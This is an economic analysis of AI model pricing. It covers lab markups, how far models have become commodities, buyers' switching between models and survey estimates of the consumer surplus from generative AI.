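When chips are scarce, revenue rises with capability even if the labs' models are identical. Suppose that each task normally needs $1 of computing, that there are only enough chips for a million tasks a day, and that the millionth most valuable task is worth $20 to its user. The price will rise to $20, since any lower price would attract more tasks than the chips can serve. If better models then double the value of every task, the price doubles to $40. But revenue responds just as much to more users with the same old tasks, because they also raise the value of the last task served.

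The labs may not keep the money. If they rent chips by the month, each lab will bid up to $20 for the computing behind one task, and the data center owner collects the extra $19. If data centers are plentiful but chips are scarce, the chip maker collects it instead. A lab that signed a long contract before the shortage pays the old rate and keeps the difference until the contract ends. The lab reports the same revenue in all these cases, and the gain appears only in the profits of whichever company collects it.

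### Paying for training

Bertrand's price covers the cost of serving each task and leaves nothing to pay for training the model. A lab that expected to sell at its marginal cost of $1 forever would never spend $1 billion on training. In the long run, some labs leave the market, the labs that remain charge more than marginal cost, or somebody else covers the loss. Investors have covered it for the large labs, and a company that releases an open-weight model may be counting on profits from another business.

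Prices that recover training costs still don't track value, because the markup needed to break even depends on how many tasks a model serves. A model that cost $1 billion to train and serves 500 million tasks in its lifetime needs a markup of $2 a task. If each task costs $1 to run, the price must average $3, whether a task is worth $10 or $100 to the user. With 5 billion tasks, the markup needed is only 20 cents.

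Labs have little time to earn that markup. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, at a gross margin of 60%, a model's annualized revenue a month after launch must be about 2.6 to 3.1 times its training cost to recover that cost. Labs keep investing partly because they carry data, methods and a trained base into the next model. A lab's lead over the other leading developers shrinks by roughly 40–50% a year, much more slowly than a single model loses its share. Income from one model is therefore a poor basis for judging whether a lab's research pays off.

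### Switching costs, brand, bundles and separate prices

A business that has built its software around one lab's model has to test and adapt a replacement before it can switch. If that work costs the equivalent of $3 a task, the lab can charge the business up to $4 even when a rival offers an identical model at $1. Labs also compete to sign up customers, so they may give back part of that future markup through free credits or low introductory prices. Revenue would then understate the models' value at first and overstate it later.

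Some buyers can switch models with very little effort. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenRouter gives developers one interface to hundreds of models and lets them name one model as a fallback for another. Switching takes far more work for a company with thousands of staff, a security review and a negotiated contract.

A trusted brand has the same effect on price as a better model. If a bank would pay $5 more a task because it believes one lab will look after its data more carefully, that lab can charge $6 to its rival's $1, even if their models are equally good. Someone who sees only the price cannot tell whether the markup comes from trust or from a better model, as it did when the leader's output was worth $100 and the rival's $95.

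Bundling makes it hard to tell how much buyers paid for AI. If a software company adds an AI assistant to its office package and raises the price from $20 a month to $25, its monthly AI revenue per customer could be $5, nothing, or more than $5 if some customers would otherwise have cancelled. Ellison's slides summarize a model in which bundling by two competing firms lowers prices but still leaves buyers worse off, because they can no longer combine the best products from each firm. With many firms, bundling can instead raise profits.

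Labs can also charge different customers different prices for the same model. Suppose half of users prefer their favorite lab nine times as strongly as the other half do. In a standard pricing model from Ellison's slides, with a marginal cost of $1, two labs might charge the loyal half $10 and the rest $2, an average of $6. If they had to set a single price, it would be $2.80, and they would earn less than half as much revenue from the same users, models and tasks.

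Separate prices do not always favor the seller. If each lab knew exactly how much every user preferred one lab to the other, it could make special offers to its rival's customers, and the rival would have to respond. In the same standard model, this competition lowers prices for almost everyone and halves the average markup.

### How much innovators keep

All of these departures from Bertrand's model let sellers keep some of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how much innovators had kept across the American economy in a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Schumpeterian profits are the profits a firm earns from innovating, on top of an ordinary return on its capital. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Nordhaus wanted to know whether rapid technical progress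 in the 1990s had brought innovating firms a similar rise in profits.

In Nordhaus's model, an innovation lowers the cost of producing something. The innovator keeps part of the saving by pricing above the new cost, and buyers get the rest through lower prices. The innovator's share shrinks each year as rivals copy the idea, patents expire and better products arrive, while society keeps the whole saving. Using data on the American non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and judged that this share shrank by about 20% a year.

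In a simplified version of the calculation, an innovation saves society $100 every year from now on. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and less than $1 by the tenth. At an interest rate of 9%, the innovator's profits are worth about $26 today and society's savings about $1,200. The innovator's share is 2.2%, which is Nordhaus's 2004 estimate, though some later authors cite about 3%.

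Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and reached the same broad conclusion, that producers captured a tiny part of the gains. He blamed the 1990s bubble in technology shares on investors who ignored this. If alchemists learned to turn lead into gold, competition among them would push the price of gold down to little more than that of lead, and an alchemist who had expected to get rich at today's gold price would be disappointed.

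Nordhaus's 2.2% is a profit share, so dividing AI revenue by it does not give total value. For OpenAI and Anthropic's combined September run-rate of $121 billion, the result would be $5.5 trillion a year. That calculation treats all revenue as profit, but most of a lab's revenue goes on computing, staff and other costs. In Bertrand's example, when a $100 task is sold at cost, the seller's revenue is 1% of total value and its profit share is zero. With a $5 lead, the revenue share is 6% and the profit share is about 5%. The 2.2% can't be applied to the labs' profits either, because both labs were making losses at the time.

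Econlib (2004), an economics website, reported the 2.2% soon after it came out and quoted a commentator, Tim Worstall, who complained that entrepreneurs were being treated unfairly. The figure depends on several assumptions, including how fast the innovator's share of the gain shrinks. If it shrank by 10% a year instead of 20%, the simplified calculation would give about 3.3%. Even if it never shrank, the answer would be 7%, so the conclusion that innovators keep a small minority of the gain depends mainly on the estimate of their initial share.

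That estimate counts all productivity growth as a gain from innovation, although some of it comes from other sources such as public research and better schooling, so it makes the innovators' share look too small. It also leaves out the rewards innovators receive as salaries and stock options, which company accounts record as costs rather than profits. But official statistics miss much of the benefit of new and free products, so the true gain to society may be larger than Nordhaus could measure, and the innovators' share smaller than he estimated.

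Firms' shares also vary widely around this half-century average. A drug company with a strong patent can keep far more than 2% of what its drug is worth, while a firm whose idea spreads at once may keep nothing. AI labs could be above or below the average. Competitors seem to catch up with them two to three times as fast as Nordhaus assumed, which would lower their share, but nobody has measured how much of a new model's value they keep at the start.

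## How close AI models are to a commodity: evidence from prices and switching

A market is commoditized when buyers see rival products as interchangeable and choose on price. If AI models were commoditized, equally capable models would sell at about the same price, that price would be close to the cost of computing, and a lab that charged more would soon lose its customers. As of late 2026, the cheapest models nearly fit this description, while the strongest do not, though the premium buyers pay for them has tended to fade within months of release.

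### The price of a fixed level of performance

List prices per token are hard to compare over time because the models behind them keep improving. Epoch AI therefore picks a benchmark score, such as GPT-4's in 2023, and tracks the price of the cheapest model that scores at least as well. This price drops when a new, cheaper model reaches the score, even if no lab has cut the price of an existing model. According to N47's *The AI price collapse has only just begun*, an investor's blog post, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a median of 50-fold a year, and 200-fold a year after January 2024. The fall in the post's own example is much slower, with GPT-4's level of ability costing about $30 per million tokens in 2023 and under $1.50 by early 2025, a 20-fold fall in about two years. The rate depends heavily on the score and starting price chosen.

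Epoch AI's method tracks the best deal on the market, whether or not anyone buys it. Zhang and colleagues instead studied developers' purchases on OpenRouter from early 2024 to October 2026. They estimated how price varied with capability, speed and other features, then tracked the price of a model with fixed features, giving more weight to more heavily used models. That price fell by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold.

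List prices of models already on sale changed in only 3.5% of weekly observations. For the same models followed from week to week, the average price, weighted by use, rose by about 11% a year, because the launch discounts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash ended once those models had won users. Capability got cheaper because new models offered more for the money. Developers used most of that gain to buy better models, so the average price they paid per token fell by only 17% a year. It would have fallen much faster if they had wanted only the cheapest model that met a fixed standard.

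*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models by their list price per million input tokens. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among models under $0.50 and every 1.6 years among those between $0.50 and $5, while prices above $5 showed no clear trend. Sorting by price weakens this result, because a flagship model leaves the top group when its price drops below $5. The sorting is also inconsistent, because GPT-4, at $30, belongs in the top group, but Du uses it as the starting point of the middle group's decline.

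| What the measure follows | Source | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model reaching a fixed score | Epoch AI, median | −98% |
| Models in use, with features held fixed | Zhang and colleagues | −71% |
| Average price paid per token | Zhang and colleagues | −17% |
| The same models from week to week | Zhang and colleagues | +11% |
| List prices under $0.50 | Du | −47% |
| List prices from $0.50 to $5 | Du | −36% |
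| List prices above $5 | Du | no clear trend |

None of these figures measures how far prices are above cost. If a lab halves the computing each token needs and then halves its price, its percentage markup stays the same, and even a monopolist would pass on part of the saving. Du finds that prices began falling faster in May 2024 and attributes this to competition. That month, GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 per million input tokens, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek offered a model for $0.14. The timing fits a price war, but a series of 60 prices would show the same break if several labs had released more efficient models at once.

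### What businesses pay per token

Ramp, a company that manages business spending, calculates an effective price for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by dividing what its customers spend on them by the number of tokens they use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that this price fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September. In late October, *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) put it at about $0.63, 48% below a peak now given as $1.22. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026), reported a further 21% drop in the month to early November, which would leave it at $0.50 to $0.55. A separate index from the data company Silicon Data fell from $2.07 in late May to under $1 in October.

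Part of the fall comes from direct price cuts. In August OpenAI cut the price of its low-priced GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of its mid-tier GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic also announced cuts.

Customers also moved to cheaper models. The share of tokens going to frontier models (Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol) fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September, and some firms told Ramp that they had made a cheaper model the default for all staff. This shift explains only a little of the fall in price. In September, frontier models accounted for 67.7% of spending and about 45% of tokens, so they cost roughly 2.6 times as much per token as other models. At that ratio, a drop from 53% to 45% lowers the average price by about 7%. Over roughly the same weeks, OpenAI's effective price fell 38% and Anthropic's fell 22%. The frontier share of tokens was also still higher in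 early September than at the start of July, so the drop since August is weak evidence of a lasting move away from the strongest models.

Caching lowers the effective price without any change in competition. An AI agent resends its earlier work to the model at each step, and labs charge much less for text they have already stored. Suppose new input costs $2 per million tokens and stored input costs $0.20. An app that sends only new text pays $2 per million tokens, while an agent whose input is 90% stored pays $0.38. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that growing use of agents has lowered prices in this way. Agents also use many more tokens per job, so a job may not get cheaper even when the price per token falls.

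Customers switching to open-weight models cannot explain the fall in Ramp's index, because the index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. It may explain part of the fall in Silicon Data's index, which drops when customers shift to lower-priced models. Price cuts and discounts together reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $600 million, only about 3.5% of that revenue, so outright price cuts also seem to have been small for most of the summer.

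Ramp's customers used more tokens in August and September but spent about the same, and in October their AI spending grew only 1.65%. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), which uses different data, reports that from October to November token use rose 79%, the average price fell 39%, and spending rose 8%. Dividing the log change in token use by the log change in price gives a price elasticity of about 1.2. But token use was growing quickly before prices fell, so some of the increase would have happened anyway, and the true response to price is probably smaller.

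Spending by Ramp's customers is an unreliable guide to the labs' total revenue. In August and September it was roughly in line with Anthropic's run-rate, which grew by about 9% over the two months. But in October, Ramp's customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens, while Anthropic's run-rate rose by about 14%. Customers outside America and large companies that buy through cloud providers could explain the gap.

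### How buyers respond to price and quality

If AI models were interchangeable, small price differences would lead many buyers to switch. *State of AI* found a weak relation between price and use across models, but that doesn't show how readily buyers would switch, because models also differ in quality. For example, if three models cost $1, $3 and $10 per million tokens and each served 100 million tokens a day, use would not vary with price. Yet customers may choose the $10 model because it is better, and most of them might leave if its lab doubled the price. Measuring how buyers respond to price requires a price change unrelated to quality or demand.

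Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate price elasticity from DeepSeek's January 2025 release of V3 and R1, which were priced at about a tenth of the established labs' models. They expected rivals to cut prices by different amounts, but the rivals' posted prices hardly changed. The same test gave similar answers for every other eight-week period in their data, so it was picking up ordinary differences between cheap and expensive models. Their estimated elasticity of about 0.7 may therefore be too low. The labs' lack of response also suggests that AI models are not a commodity, because sellers of a commodity could not have ignored a rival that was ten times cheaper.

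In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer and colleagues estimated short-run price elasticities just above one, which means a price cut barely changes total spending in the short run.

Buyers respond much more strongly to capability than to price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another wins about 15 times the share at the same price. One standard deviation is roughly what a year of progress adds to the models that developers typically use. Given the estimated response to price, a model a year behind would have to cost about one-fiftieth as much to win the same share. The discount needed is probably much smaller, because the study probably underestimates the price response. If buyers were about three times as sensitive to price, the model would have to cost a quarter as much, which is still a large discount.

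Demand has become somewhat less responsive to capability. A capability lead of one standard deviation multiplied a model's share by about 24 before May 2025 and by about 13 afterwards, while the response to price did not change. Zhang and colleagues note that by then traffic was concentrated on a few frontier models that differed little in capability.

Developers switch models quickly, but mostly when a better one comes out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. Its price never changed, but it lost three quarters of that share in the four weeks after Anthropic released a successor in late February 2025. Rivals also released comparable models in those weeks. Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can shift "billions of dollars of business spend" from one provider to another in a month. Fast switching can therefore happen in a market where quality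 matters a great deal.

*Demand for LLMs*, which also uses OpenRouter data, found that new models gain users within weeks and then level off. Some releases mainly took users from existing models, while others mainly added new use. Many apps also used several models at once. If the models were interchangeable, apps would have little reason to do this except to keep a backup.

Some business customers are slow to switch models. Ramp found that in April 2026 firms paid an average of $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and $1.42 for the far stronger GPT-5.5. Differences in caching or in the mix of input and output tokens may explain part of that gap. The rest probably exists because some firms built software around the older model and have not found time to replace it.

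### Open-weight models

Access to an open-weight model is the closest thing to a commodity in this market, because any company with the hardware can sell the same model. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that a company can get current Nvidia servers, download the weights of the Chinese model Kimi, offer it on OpenRouter, and soon earn more than the computing costs.

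If buyers saw open models as equal to closed ones, few would pay for closed models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reported that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. Closed models still had about 80% of usage. Demirer and colleagues found a similar price gap, about 90%, between open and closed models with comparable benchmark results.

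Open-weight models have gained share among developers who can switch models easily. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter reached about a third by late 2025, according to *State of AI*. Chinese open-weight models went from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Competition among open-weight models also grew. Two DeepSeek models served more than half of all open-weight tokens in late 2024, and a year later no single model served more than a quarter.

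Ordinary businesses use open-weight models much less. In Ramp's September data, 6.4% of the firms that spent anything on AI used them. That figure is probably too high, because Ramp counts any firm that uses a routing platform, and those platforms sell closed models too.

A cheaper model can cost more overall when mistakes are expensive. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers should compare the cost of a completed task, which is the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. That formula leaves out the staff time that a failed attempt wastes. Suppose a cheap model costs 5 cents an attempt and succeeds half the time, a premium model costs 30 cents and succeeds 90% of the time, and each failure costs $5 of an employee's time. Under PitchBook's formula, a completed task costs 10 cents with the cheap model and about 33 cents with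 the premium one. With staff time included, it costs $5.10 with the cheap model and about 89 cents with the premium one.

| Model | Success rate | Model cost per finished task | Staff cost per finished task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 50% | $0.10 | $5.00 | $5.10 |
| Premium | 90% | $0.33 | $0.56 | $0.89 |
| Cheap, improved | 89% | $0.06 | $0.62 | $0.67 |

The buyer does best to use the premium model until the cheap one succeeds about 86% of the time, and then to switch. This could explain why buyers leave cheap models unused for so long and then move quickly. It also fits Nagle and Yue's numbers without assuming careless buyers, since a model that scores 90% as high as another on benchmarks may fail much more often at work. Nagle and Yue's figures are not enough to tell how much of the saving that buyers pass up is real and how much reflects failures, security rules or the cost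 of switching.

### Markups at the leading labs

In a commodity market, a lab's revenue would barely cover its computing costs. Patel estimates that computing costs $10–15 million a year per megawatt, and that Anthropic's revenue from serving customers has reached as much as $50 million a year per megawatt. That would be a gross margin of 70–80%, before research and other costs. By contrast, he says OpenAI lost money on each request when it ran GPT-4 on older Nvidia chips.

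Public figures roughly support Patel's estimate for Anthropic. He puts its computing at just under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and above 5 by the end, and says that labs have used about 40% of their computing to serve customers. If Anthropic had 4 gigawatts in September, about 1.6 served customers, and its $71 billion revenue run-rate is about $44 million per megawatt used to serve them. Including the computing used for research and training, revenue is only about $18 million per megawatt. Anthropic can therefore have a large markup on each token and an operating result close to zero.

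Anthropic's margins grew while prices fell. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* cites PitchBook's estimate that Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024 to about 40% in 2025, which means its spending per dollar of revenue fell from almost two dollars to about 60 cents. In Bertrand's model of identical products, prices would have fallen as fast as computing costs, leaving the margin at zero.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that the industry's economics are getting worse, because token prices have fallen this year while the cost of renting chips has risen. Those two trends alone don't show this, because the number of tokens produced per chip can also rise. If the rent on a chip rises from $2 to $3 an hour, but newer chips and better software raise output from 2 million tokens an hour to 6 million, the computing cost per million tokens falls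 from $1 to 50 cents. Patel puts this year's chips at 3–5 times the performance per watt of the previous generation. Higher rents still hurt a lab that needs extra computing at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

High margins could come from a shortage of computing instead of better models. If the shortage were the only cause, companies that run open-weight models on the same chips would earn about as much per megawatt as the leading labs do. Patel and his host, Dwarkesh Patel, agree that the leading labs earn far more than other companies, which points to better models, stronger brands or customers who find it hard to leave. The owners of scarce computing are taking part of the gain. SpaceX has rented out capacity at $25–40 million per megawatt, two to three times the usual price.

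Patel also says that revenue per megawatt stalls or falls when labs hold back their best models for safety reasons, because rivals catch up with the models those labs are selling. That fits the theory that a lab's markup depends on its lead over rivals.

Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Anthropic's effective price jumped when it launched Fable 5 in March, and OpenAI's jumped when it launched Sol in July. Both increases later faded. Kharazian told Roytburg that businesses will still pay high prices, but that they compare the expensive models with mid-tier ones that "are also really good".

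In early September Ramp's customers paid Anthropic 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents. Roytburg writes that Anthropic had charged nearly double all year, though the two labs' price declines since August 1 imply a ratio nearer 1.5 then. Kharazian sees the gap as a sign that Anthropic probably has some pricing power, but thinks this advantage is "wearing down" as OpenAI wins a growing share of tokens with lower prices. The gap in average prices is ambiguous evidence of pricing power, because Anthropic's average would be higher if its customers used its most expensive models more often, even with the same markup on every model. Revenue per megawatt is better evidence because it accounts for the cost of computing.

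### Which tiers look like commodities, and since when

Budget models now sell much like a commodity. As recently as April, businesses paid about 7 cents per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 40 cents for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. In August OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, which its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said made it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. In October Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 and cut prices by 90% to match Luna, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Bertrand's model predicts this kind of price matching when buyers see products as equal.

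Mid-tier models such as Sonnet and Terra are moving the same way, but more slowly. Companies increasingly choose them over frontier models, and the most experienced users may be leading this shift. Kharazian told Phillips that the heaviest AI users are slowing their spending the most, though the data on this group are noisy. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) describes a peak in July, but Ramp's next release showed spending per employee in the top 1% of firms rising 9% in October. Ramp had already revised its July figure from about $7,400 to $8,000 as late transactions came in.

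New uses may suit cheaper models better. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, but customer support's share had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian expects support work to rely on fast, inexpensive models. If use keeps spreading to this kind of work, more of the market will be in the tiers where prices are close to cost.

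Frontier models are not yet a commodity. They accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September, and cost much more per token than other models. PitchBook's chart of July list prices shows one cluster of models at a "commodity floor" and another at a "reliability premium", with only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro between them. On OpenRouter, the ten best-selling models earned 88% of revenue in a typical week. Most business spending therefore still goes to models whose price depends on their lab's lead.

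The market as a whole has become less concentrated. Du calculated that its Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five equal sellers. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over the same period. The 2026 figure is still above 1,800, the level above which the American antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines call a market highly concentrated.

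Lower concentration did not push prices steadily towards cost. GPT-4-level models got cheap in 2024, but a single Claude model dominated paid use on OpenRouter in early 2025, and Ramp's effective price peaked for 2026 in late February or March. The price cuts since August are the clearest move towards commodity pricing so far, and they have been deepest in the budget tier. Competition may also increase among the top models. In October 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, up from 4.1% in September, and Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

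## Estimates of consumer surplus from generative AI

Since most chatbot users pay nothing, a group of economists at Stanford and other universities has asked users directly how much they value the tools. From their latest survey, the economists estimate that American users' consumer surplus was $183 billion a year as of July 2026, far more than those users spend on AI. The gap is probably real, but its size is much less certain because it depends largely on how a minority of enthusiastic users answered one hypothetical question.

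### How choice experiments work

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered each American Facebook user in their study a single payment, between $1 and $1,000, to give up Facebook for a month. Each answer shows only whether that person values a month of Facebook at more than the amount offered, but when many people answer at each price, the share who refuse traces out a demand curve.

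The researchers told participants that they would carry out one in every 200 choices. If a selected person had accepted the offer, the researchers paid them after checking that they had stayed off Facebook for the month. This gave people a reason to answer truthfully. The size of the offer didn't depend on the answer, so someone who would give up Facebook for $60 but refused $80, hoping for more, would only lose a deal they wanted.

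The median user wanted $48.49 to give up Facebook in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The 95% confidence intervals ($32 to $72 and $27 to $52) overlap so much that the fall may be due to chance. As one would expect, people valued Facebook more if they spent longer on it or had more friends there, and less if they also used Instagram or YouTube, which can partly replace it.

The same researchers ran a cheaper, hypothetical version with about 65,000 responses, asking people to imagine losing a whole category of product for a year. In 2017 the median valuation was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $322 for social media, $168 for music and $155 for messaging. The messaging figure looks oddly low beside a real-stakes experiment in a European laboratory, where students' median price for giving up WhatsApp alone for one month was €536. Europeans may depend on WhatsApp more than Americans do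 on any messaging app, but the contrast suggests that answers can vary enormously with the people and the question.

When prices vary, economists can estimate consumer surplus from what people buy. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn et al., 2016) did this for UberX, Uber's low-cost service. When drivers are scarce, Uber calculates a multiplier to many decimal places, rounds it, and applies it to the normal fare. A rider whose multiplier was 1.249 saw a fare of 1.2 times the normal one, while a rider at 1.251 saw 1.3 times, though conditions were nearly identical. Comparing the share of riders who booked at each price shows how people respond to price alone.

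Across almost 50 million Uber sessions in four American cities, a 10% higher fare typically reduced rides by only 4–6%. Researchers estimated a consumer surplus of $2.88 billion in 2015, or $1.57 for every dollar riders spent at the normal fare. That was more than six times what Uber kept, since most of each fare goes to the driver. The estimate describes the short run, roughly what riders would lose if the app failed for a day. Over a year they could buy a car or find another service, so the lasting loss would probably be smaller.

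Chatbots are harder to study this way because most users face a price of zero that never changes.

### The surveys of AI users

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked AI users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month starting the next morning. Each person saw one of seven payment offers: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies, with quotas to match the American population by age, gender and ethnicity. After data cleaning, the sample was 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

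The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers. The estimated share of users who accept an offer of p dollars is

share accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

where α sets how willing people are to accept small sums, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The median is the offer that half of users accept, which works out as e^(−α/β). For March 2026 it was $11.48.

The mean is the area under the demand curve, calculated by adding up, for each dollar, the share of users who would refuse an offer of that size. If 60% of users refuse $10 and about 60% refuse $11, the step between those offers adds about 60 cents to the mean. The researchers stopped at $500, their highest offer, and got a mean of $124.50. The published median and mean imply that α is about −1.0 and β about 0.41. With those values, about 27% of users would give up AI for a month for $1, 56% would for $20,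 and 82% would for $500.

A separate national survey found that 56% of adults used generative AI, and 56% of the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 is 115.3 million people. Multiplying that number by the mean surplus of $124.50 per user per month and by 12 months gives a national total of $172 billion a year.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median value per user per month | $3.40 | $11.48 | – |
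| Mean value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 | slightly below March |
| Users aged 18–64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million | at least 122 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion | $183 billion |

The July 2026 total comes from the web page where Brynjolfsson and colleagues track the estimate as part of their GDP-B work. They report that the total was 58% higher than a year earlier and that value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all the growth in those four months came from new users. A total of $183 billion with a mean of at most $124.50 implies at least 122 million users.

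Of the factors measured, how often people used AI best predicted the value they placed on it. The median value was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. Using AI at work added $9.10, and having a paid subscription added $2.90. College education made no clear difference.

The median user valued generative AI at $11.48 a month, or about $138 a year, which is a little less than the 2017 medians for music and messaging and far below those for email and search. Collis, one of the researchers, reports in a slide deck, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, that ten digital goods together create $1.29 trillion a year of consumer surplus in the United States. AI's surplus in early 2026 was about an eighth of that, even when calculated from the mean valuation rather than the median.

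### How much depends on the highest valuations

Multiplying the median by the number of users gives about $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of the headline figure. A total should use the mean, because the few people who value AI very highly add to society's gains. But the mean is only as accurate as the estimate of what those people would accept to give AI up.

With β at 0.41, nearly half of the $124.50 comes from the part of people's valuations above $200 a month, and fewer than a quarter of users have valuations that high. The total therefore depends heavily on the maximum valuation the researchers count. The next table applies the same fitted curve with different maximums.

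| Highest monthly value counted | Mean per user per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38 | $53 billion |
| $200 | $64 | $89 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $201 | $278 billion |

When β is below one, the area under this type of curve is infinite, so the formula gives a finite surplus only with a cap. The $1,000 row is an extrapolation, since nobody saw an offer above $500.

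Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their cap as conservative because the calculation counts the 12% of respondents who refused even $500 as valuing AI at exactly $500. This is a fair defense of the cap, but the curve implies that about 17–18% should have refused. It seems to overstate refusals at the highest prices, where errors affect the estimate most. A curve with the same median that passed through the observed 12% would have a mean of about $100, giving a total of about $138 billion.

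Careless answers also push the mean up. Suppose users' true mean is $100 and one in ten respondents picks yes or no at random. Half of these careless respondents would refuse any given offer, even $500, so as a group they would appear to value AI at $250 on average. The measured mean would be 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $250 = $115. To screen for carelessness, the researchers included a fake AI product in the list of tools, which nobody selected, and a direct attention check, which more than 99% of people passed. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but someone who reads the question and finds it silly may still give an answer that means little.

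Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified this as a weakness of the method in their 2019 study. They found that random noise barely moves the median but can distort the rest of the curve, and a few people with extreme valuations can have "undue influence". They recommended much larger samples.

### Whether value per user has risen

The paper reports that the mean rose 27%, from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. It gives the 2025 median as $3.40 in the abstract, $3.39 in a table and $2.27 in the text.

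Collis shows the answers behind a mean of $98. The offers were different from those in the paper, and the highest was $400.

| Offer | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who kept AI | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

Joining these seven points with straight lines, starting from 100% at a price of zero, gives an area under the curve of $98 up to $400. The curve crosses 50% between $3 and $7, or at $3.40 if interpolated on a logarithmic scale. Both results match the 2025 figures in the paper, so the $2.27 is probably an error. The match also suggests that the 2025 mean covers prices only up to $400, while the 2026 mean covers prices up to $500.

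If so, the two means aren't comparable. The range from $400 to $500 adds about $18 to the 2026 mean. Without it, the 2026 mean would be about $106, and value per user would have risen by about 8% instead of 27%. An 8% rise could be sampling error, because with 200 to 300 people answering at each offer, each mean has a margin of error of very roughly $13. The slight fall between March and July 2026 could also be chance.

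The median more than tripled over the same period, and the cap can't explain that. But the demand curve is so flat around the median that a small shift in the curve moves the median a long way. About 45% of users would have refused $10 in 2025, and about 51% would have in 2026. That is a real increase if it holds up, but a much smaller change than the tripling suggests.

The estimate of the number of users is more reliable. It rose by 17% between the two surveys, based on the paper's main table, although the conclusion gives 21%. Most of the growth in total surplus since mid-2025 may therefore come from more people using AI.

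### Hypothetical answers from an online sample

Nobody in the AI surveys had to give anything up, and people often answer differently when nothing is at stake. Researchers call this difference hypothetical bias. In many studies people overstate what they would pay, but Collis reports that valuations of Facebook with real stakes were 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. People may find it easier to say yes to $10 in a survey than to delete an app they open every day. If AI users behave the same way, the surveys understate AI's value. But one product is weak evidence, and people use chatbots for different things than they use Facebook.

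Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that hypothetical bias is a concern but argue that any bias probably affects each survey similarly, which would make changes over time more reliable than levels. This argument holds only if the surveys use the same question, offers and calculation, and the 2025 offers seem to have been different.

The sample may also contain too many heavy users. In March 2026, 25.5% of respondents reported having a paid AI subscription, including those whose employer paid. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used credit and debit card records covering 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% were paying one of the four main AI providers in April 2026. Since a little over half of adults use AI, that is about one user in twenty. Employers' subscriptions and smaller AI products explain some, but probably not all, of the gap between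 one in twenty and one in four.

The researchers address this by surveying only AI users and taking the number of users from an outside source. This corrects the count of users, but the surveyed users may still value AI more than typical users do. People who do paid online surveys spend a lot of time at a computer, and frequent use of AI is the strongest predictor of a high valuation.

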